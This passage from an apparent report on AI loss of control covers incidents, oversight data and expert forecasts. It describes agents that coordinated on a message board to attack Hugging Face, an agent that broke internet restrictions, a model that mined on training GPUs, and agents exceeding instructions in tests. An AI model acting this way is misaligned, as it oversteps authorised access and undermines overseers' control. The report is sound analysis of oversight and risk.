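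METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were 20,000, about 3.5% joined the attack on Hugging Face. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Contact with other agents may have led them to join, but agents stuck on impossible tasks were also more likely to find the board.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which agents sometimes went beyond their instructions. Even a full count of these incidents would be weak evidence about ordinary use, because the institute had turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters and allowed internet access, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. The controlled office and server tests are better evidence of how agents behave in everyday work.

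Disclosure is also selective. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. This split probably reflects what the companies publish more than how their agents behave. Another 18 came from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for such disclosures.

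Even a detailed investigation depends on what the company provides. OpenAI set the scope of METR's review, which left out the later attack on OpenAI's own research cluster. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. METR acknowledges considering that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings. The investigators also had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack under review.

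Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting does not collect enough information, such as users' instructions, to understand these incidents. A public count of runs, with the safeguards in place during each, would help show how often they happen, which is unknown.

Many of the most serious cases come from tests with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Such cases may overstate the danger from products with full safeguards. But METR believes that most of the incidents it took from public documents happened in real use, so testing conditions can't explain them all.

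People regained control in every recorded incident. This is encouraging, but it is partly because incidents are recorded only when someone notices them, so agents that hid well or left no obvious damage would be missing. OpenAI's staff took weeks to recognise what the message board meant, even though the agents made little effort to hide from people.

### Whether scarcity drove any of them

A shortage of resources does not appear to have started any of the three main cases. ROME took GPUs, which are scarce, but its developers do not report that a shortage prompted it. The Hugging Face agents mostly took information and access, which are not scarce in the same way, since the owner of a copied password still has it.

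The lack of a permitted way to finish the task explains the Hugging Face case better. It also fits an earlier episode at OpenAI on 8 May, when an agent needed files from the internet for a spreadsheet task but had no internet access, so it tried to break through the restrictions. In the office tests, blocking the approved way to finish a task had a similar effect. Shortages can also block approved ways of working, so these incidents indirectly support the idea that shortages would lead agents to overreach. However, some agents in the UK tests went beyond their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended.

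Scarcity affected who took risks during the Hugging Face incident. Each agent had a limited computing budget, and when an experiment could end the run of the agent that tried it, some agents recruited others that had little budget left. Scarcity influenced how the agents worked together, but it was not the reason they began looking for ways to cheat.

The agents also caused shortages. ROME's mining left less computing power for training, and OpenAI's agents used the software service so heavily that it stopped working. The service could fail without any agent having that as a goal, because many agents were using it at once, as when the simulated agents crowded onto one server.

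## How much is delegated now, and how well people check it

People now hand AI agents a large share of the work in software and AI research, but still choose most of the goals. How well they check the results varies widely. Doctors often become more accurate overall with AI advice, but some abandon a correct answer when the advice is wrong. These findings are relevant to the first three conditions of the delegation route: institutions hand over important decisions, review stops working, and people become unable to do without the system.

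### Agents in AI research

Some of the most detailed figures come from companies that both build AI and use it heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish the tasks the company's researchers delegate. In October, agents working without help finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes, the mix of tasks changed over the same months, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

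These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. According to OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), people had stepped in to steer the agents at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

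Agents do so much work that it is hard to supervise closely. In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that we need to know how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

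A researcher who spent all eight hours of a workday supervising could spend about ten and a half minutes on each hour of agent work. With two hours a day for supervision, that falls to less than three minutes. These figures are a rough guide, because an agent that monitors a training run overnight may produce little that anyone needs to read.

Delegation to AI has also begun to replace some of the help that researchers used to get from one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Stopping was probably sensible, and the team could easily start again while its members still know the equipment. But an alternative to AI can disappear this way without anyone deciding that it should.

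Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people oversee agents' actions, which would be a better measure of control than the amount of work delegated.

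A company can use agents heavily and still be able to stop them. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its training fell sharply, though, while teams rebuilt their workflows.

However, restricting one system may move the work to another. In August, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model, and the computing power used for training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

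### What users approve and what they interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a wider group of people, using records of ordinary users of Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks for permission before each action. Users can choose to approve all actions automatically instead. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had used it around 750 times.

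When Claude works as an agent, its median turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when something went wrong.

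Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In 32% of cases, they stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had received enough help. We therefore can't infer from a higher interruption rate how many harmful actions people caught or missed.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Overall, 73% of the actions appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones. Complex work gets less supervision partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

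Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff later reviewed the work or whether an action was only simulated. About half of the actions were in software engineering, while finance, sales and customer service each made up at most a few percent. Little of this activity involved decisions about important resources. But the sample covers only one developer's models up to early 2026 and leaves out older automation such as trading algorithms.

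### Who decides what, and who has time to review it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made around 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. On average, the agent took about ten actions per instruction.

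This is mostly reassuring if control means being able to set a goal and reach it. But how the goal is carried out can determine who is harmed, as the agent's contracts with data centres did in the heatwave. A person who makes every planning decision may still not know about the most important decision made while carrying out the plan.

People who understood their task well delegated more per instruction. In sessions that Claude rated as expert, each instruction led to about 12 actions, compared with five in novice sessions. When they ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. So at present, the people who delegate the most also tend to be the best at noticing mistakes. That could change if people no longer learn their field by doing the work themselves.

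Checking can also become the slowest part of a job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review is now the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Suppose a program used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and an agent now writes it in 48 minutes. Halving the review time would once have shortened the job by 10%, but now it would shorten it by 36%, because review takes up most of the remaining time. Delegating the work therefore makes it more tempting to delegate the checking too, even if human review is as useful as ever.

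OpenAI's mathematical work shows why checking still matters. On 6 October, the company released a set of results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions that a computer can check. The next day, it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that people can safely delegate work with less trust when it is easy to check, a property they call verifiability. Mathematics is close to the best case. There is no proof checker for a power contract or a welfare decision, and an error in one may go unnoticed until it harms someone.

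### Handing over personal decisions

People also delegate to AI in ordinary conversation, where no employer has set rules for it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looked for what it calls situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values.

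Severe problems were rare. The most common, that a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In other cases, users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, sent them more or less as written and came straight back for the next one. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Most of these figures measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person did next. Sharma and colleagues point out that it can be reasonable to defer to someone else's judgment, and that a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to live by their own values.

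More worryingly, moderate or severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave feedback could explain this. Users also gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. If companies train models on what users approve of in the moment, the models may encourage people to hand over judgments they would later prefer to have made themselves.

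The study covers individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment is about institutions, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection. Teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If those teams win while their human members mostly relay the AI's judgments, important work could drift away from human values even though a person still signs it.

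### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Research on how people supervise machines long predates language models. In a 2010 review of work on aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished complacency (relying on automated advice) from automation bias (adopting that advice without checking it independently). According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced both to how people divide their attention. People have little reason to check a system closely when it is nearly always right.

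Medicine is a good place to test how well people check AI advice, because researchers can compare doctors' answers before and after they see it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

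The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's advice. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%).

Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no source that supported the wrong advice, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported it. The sources may explain only part of this difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. Physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read its sources more generously.

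*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that when medical experts in pathology changed their judgments to agree with an AI, they gave up correct judgments more often than they corrected mistakes. The experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assisted assessments, they switched to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them give up correct judgments more often, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse. The sample was too small for a proper statistical test of that effect.

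A third experiment, a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found much less harm. Pathologists became less accurate with AI in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of these met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

One reason for the difference is that the lung model was wrong in only 120 observations, about 2.3%, while the dermatology system was wrong on roughly one question in eight. The harm from bad advice depends on both how often the advice is bad and how readily people follow it.

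This means results can improve while human oversight gets worse. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 12% of the cases a doctor would get right alone, and the doctor follows the wrong advice a third of the time. Four in 100 of these patients are harmed. If a better system is wrong in only 2% of these cases, at most two in 100 are harmed, even if the doctor now follows every wrong answer and so catches none of the system's errors.

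Explaining the advice does not reliably solve this problem. A review in *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study that the review covers, explanations that contained significant errors still made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown.

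The same review describes three randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. These trials measured diagnostic accuracy, which is only one part of a supervisor's job. They didn't test whether anyone could notice that the system had started to fail in a new way, or keep treating patients if it went offline. A hospital could overlook this, conclude that the doctor adds nothing, and cut the position to save the salary.

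### Losing the skill to take over

A supervisor who rarely does the work may become worse at it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to help find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

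If lost skill caused the whole drop, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. It also covered only a few months. Researchers would need to follow the same doctors for longer, and have some of them practise regularly without AI, to find out whether the decline continues and how easily practice reverses it.

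Whether a lost skill matters depends on what people needed it for. A driver who can't navigate by the stars is unlikely to miss the ability, and can easily tell the GPS is wrong when the car ends up on the wrong road. A doctor who can no longer spot adenomas is less able to notice when the AI misses one. In the utility example, the engineers needed their skill at scheduling power to check the agent's work, and they had no other way to replace the agent.

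Hospitals could limit the damage by having doctors do some procedures without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand. If the AI finds adenomas that the doctors miss, patients in those procedures would receive slightly worse care so that others would be safer if the system failed.

### Instructions that nobody questions

Agents also delegate to one another, and the person at the start of the chain may never see most of the instructions. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. An AI agent's zone depends on its safety training and its instructions. The agent complies with any request that doesn't trigger a clear prohibition.

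Suppose the utility's managers ask a planning agent to prevent shortfalls. It asks a second agent to secure more storage, and that agent tells a third to win the next three battery auctions. Each instruction is lawful and fits the one before it, so no agent has a reason to refuse. The third instruction doesn't mention that a neighbouring town needs the same batteries. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, and then challenge it or ask a person.

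Adding a person to an automated process helps only if that person can change the outcome. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. Blaming that person protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

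Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. A moral crumple zone forms when an institution transfers authority to a machine but leaves responsibility with an employee. A clerk who has ten seconds to approve each decision is in this position, even though every decision will be recorded as approved by a human. Anthropic estimates that 73% of agents' actions have a human in the loop, but this doesn't measure how many of those people had the time and information to say no.

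### An acne pilot in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI system issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system, from Nolla Health, can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions after they are made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

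The hypothetical utility also loosened its checks in stages, but Utah approved a plan for this before the trial started, and the sampling continues.

A simple calculation shows what such a plan can detect. Suppose each patient gets one prescription, reviewers recognise every error they see, and the weekly sample contains 20 prescriptions, a number chosen only for illustration:

| How often the system makes a certain error | Chance it appears in the first 100 patients | Chance it appears in the first 500 | Average wait to see it in the weekly sample |
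|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | about a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | nearly 10 years |

The first 500 patients are enough to reveal a common error but probably not a rare one. If reviewers noticed only about two thirds of the errors, roughly how often Chanda's physicians resisted wrong advice, the average time to notice the 1-in-1,000 error would grow from about a year to a year and a half.

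This sampling plan is probably acceptable for acne cream, since a bad choice might irritate the skin and the patient can stop using the cream. It would be much too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000. Utah also lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, where a mistake could do more damage.

Many people could reverse this delegation. In the first stage, a physician can stop a prescription before the patient receives it. Later, the company can withdraw the system, the state can end the pilot, and a patient can go to an ordinary doctor. Utah's doctors still treat acne every day, so no one would have to rebuild a lost profession. If the system works, patients will get treatment sooner and doctors will have more time for difficult cases.

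That ability would weaken if AI took over most routine prescribing and medical schools trained fewer doctors as a result. A state that wanted to end the arrangement would then have too few people to take over the prescribing, and patients would compete for the few appointments available.

### Targeting in the Iran war

Speed mattered much more in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November.

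Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault for the error, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

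These accounts fit very different explanations. An analyst may have accepted a bad recommendation without checking it, which would be automation bias. Or people may have supplied an old record of the building, which could have led even a careful human to choose the same target. Ignored warnings would point to a failure of command, with or without AI. Until the Pentagon publishes what the reviewers saw and did, the case is weak evidence that automation bias kills people in war.

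Given the number of strikes, it is still unclear what human approval meant. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Fifty people working around the clock could have spent over an hour on each. Some targets may also have been reviewed weeks before. An official statement that a human made the final decision would be true in all of these cases, but only in some of them could that person have discovered that the building was a school.

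Anyone with the authority to reject or delay the target could have prevented the strike, but nobody could undo it afterwards. The Pentagon could still reverse the delegation by ordering slower reviews, requiring fresh imagery or no longer using the system. In wartime, commanders may resist such changes if they expect the other side to gain from the delay. The people of Minab had no way to challenge the decision to strike, and US voters and legislators can't judge whether to demand changes without knowing how the military made that decision.

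## What experts estimate

No large survey has yet asked experts how likely an unintended takeover is. The closest questions either combine humanity's permanent disempowerment with its extinction or cover only deaths. Reviewers who examined existing systems in 2026 judged the current risk to be low, mainly because the systems were not yet capable enough.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each participant saw one of three versions:

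| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Spread of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

Two researchers could both have answered 5% even if one feared only an engineered pandemic and the other feared only the slow automation of government. The third version comes closest to an unintended takeover, but it covers both AI systems that seize control on purpose and people who gradually hand it over.

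The third version also got the highest answers, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, but a gap this large between the mean answers to the first and third would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

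The low response rate adds uncertainty, because nobody knows whether the 85% who didn't take part would have answered differently. If they had given a mean of 8% on the first version, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 9% instead of 16%.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers which of 11 traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. The median researcher gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. Agents in office and server tests have already done this on a small scale, so that estimate now looks too low, unless the researchers had something much more serious in mind.

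Estimates vary greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the first question. Before an event on AI risk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range. People who attend such an event are not a random sample, and the organisers had also changed the wording and offered ranges to choose from.

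### Newer panels count deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions in repeated rounds. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in that round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

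Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

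| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The overall risk therefore depends on how likely rapid progress is. If these were the only two scenarios and they were equally likely, the risk by 2100 would be roughly 6%.

These numbers are of little use for estimating the risk of an unintended takeover. The forecast would not count a takeover that left people alive and well fed but unable to choose their own future. It would also exclude one that deprived people of food and energy over decades, because too few would die in any five-year period. It would include a pandemic that someone designed with AI, even if no AI system gained any control.

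In the same round, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, will become authoritarian by 2040. Some of the voters and courts that could reverse a bad delegation would then lose that power. But human rulers could still be in charge, so the estimate isn't a forecast of AI control either.

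Forecasters avoid the question of disempowerment partly because it is hard to define. In 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The organisers counted extinction and unrecoverable collapse as existential catastrophes but couldn't find a satisfactory test for a permanent dystopia. A prosperous world in which AI systems made all the decisions would probably not have counted.

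The same people almost agreed when they considered a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction in that time. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about timing.

### What reviewers concluded about present systems

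More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including people on both sides of this argument. Its writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with others, and Sayash Kapoor, who is more sceptical of catastrophic risk. Kapoor's frequent co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser.

Experts agreed that present systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but disagreed on how likely one was in future. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts find such an outcome implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. The report also found too little evidence to say how today's capabilities would develop into a loss of control.

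Their judgement dates from February 2026, when they wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR measured an 80% success rate for an Anthropic model on tasks that take a person about three hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated in August that capabilities were insufficient, but it cited the safety report, so it was not an independent assessment.

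In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

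The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during its review.

If risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, each more capable model leaves less reason for reassurance. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

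All these assessments focus on models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies in part on the claims that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. An obedient system whose decisions nobody checks any more could pass both assessments.

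### Disagreement over gradual loss of control

Gradual loss of control gets less public attention. In September 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press article published by ABC News, sorted most doomsday scenarios into those where a superintelligence controls people and those where people misuse AI. A month later, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* introduced gradual disempowerment to a wider audience. One researcher told CBS that gradual disempowerment was "a civilization-scale problem".

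Duvenaud argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that the risk is high even if AI systems do what their operators want. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where he expects people to give AI systems more and more power voluntarily and writes, "It is unlikely that humans survive it for long." 80,000 Hours is less certain, noting disagreement about how serious the problem is and whether anyone could do much about it.

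According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar fear at a Federal Reserve event. He said society might come to rely on systems it couldn't understand and "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone acting maliciously.

Some people who doubt a sudden takeover still think a gradual one is possible. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that agents are currently too unreliable to seize control. But he expects companies to make them reliable by reorganising human work around them, and writes that "it is this re-building, not a rebellion, that I'm most worried about". If he is right, the improvements that make agents safe to use could also make them harder to do without.

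Employment forecasts give a stronger reason for doubt, because gradual disempowerment depends on AI replacing people in nearly every important role. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, which ended in February 2026. Experts expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and they attributed only about half of this fall to AI.

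On this forecast, more than half of adults would still be working or looking for work in 2050, so workers could cause serious disruption by striking. That would rule out the full version of the argument for at least a generation. However, the forecast includes unemployed people, as well as employees who approve an AI system's decisions without understanding them. People could therefore lose much of their influence at work before they lost their jobs.

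### Handing over power on purpose

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand over some decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once machines are clearly safer, insisting on human control causes more deaths.

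Mills pointed to Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both defended human agency without naming Anthropic. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

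Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a drug (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek, 2026). He pointed to essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Axios stood by its story.

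The dispute shows how these leaders want others to see them, but it is poor evidence of what most AI researchers think. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions and didn't say how many employees held the view. The leaders run competing companies, all of which sell systems that take over more human work.

Amodei's distinction is clear for driving but less clear for work that allocates scarce resources. When the utility's agent scheduled power during the heatwave, it was completing a task, but it was also deciding which households went without power, and such decisions are part of governing.

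If people deliberately handed over control and understood what they were giving up, the result would not be an unintended takeover. If they could also take control back, they would not have lost it at all. But people might knowingly give AI systems control of medicine, then transport, then energy, each for a good reason, and find that together these choices had left them unable to change course, which nobody had chosen.

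This possibility makes the surveys even harder to interpret. A respondent who expects people to hand over power willingly might count that as severe disempowerment, or might not, because people agreed to it.

### How much weight the estimates deserve

Expert forecasts of an AI takeover can't be checked against thousands of past outcomes, as weather forecasts can, so we can only test experts on related questions. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In 2025, the median expert on the newer panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year. OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, as Live Science reported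 that month in "Why would you ruin your career?".

Forecasts for the near future have also been too cautious. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

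These mistakes are a reason to pay more attention to the forecasts of rapid progress. They don't show that experts also underestimate the chance of disempowerment, which depends on how voters, companies and governments respond. Most AI researchers have no special expertise in predicting those responses.

Small changes in wording can also affect estimates more than respondents' knowledge does. Grace and colleagues' participants gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question.

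Even a clear survey answer can be hard to interpret. *Introducing LEAP* quotes a critic who pointed out that the institute running the panel had asked members what share of the panel would choose each scenario for AI progress, then reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who was 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario would answer 30%, whatever probability they gave the scenario itself. The institute revised its report.

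Experts who know more about AI safety may give better answers, but the evidence is ambiguous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the field's core concepts. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Studying the arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have studied the arguments because they were already worried.

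Estimates from well-known figures vary even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people listed define catastrophe differently, so averaging their estimates would not give a meaningful probability.

Expert opinion is still evidence. If the argument for unintended takeover contained an obvious mistake, we would expect informed people to find it and most estimates to be close to zero, but they are not. However, a median of 5% or 10% is a summary of people's judgements, not a measured accident rate. Reviews such as METR's deserve more weight on the narrower question about present systems, because the reviewers examined a detailed case and explained which parts persuaded them.

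More discussion may not bring the estimates together soon. The worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 study looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. The best ones they found would close only about one point of the 20-point gap between them.

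## Warning signs and how they could be measured

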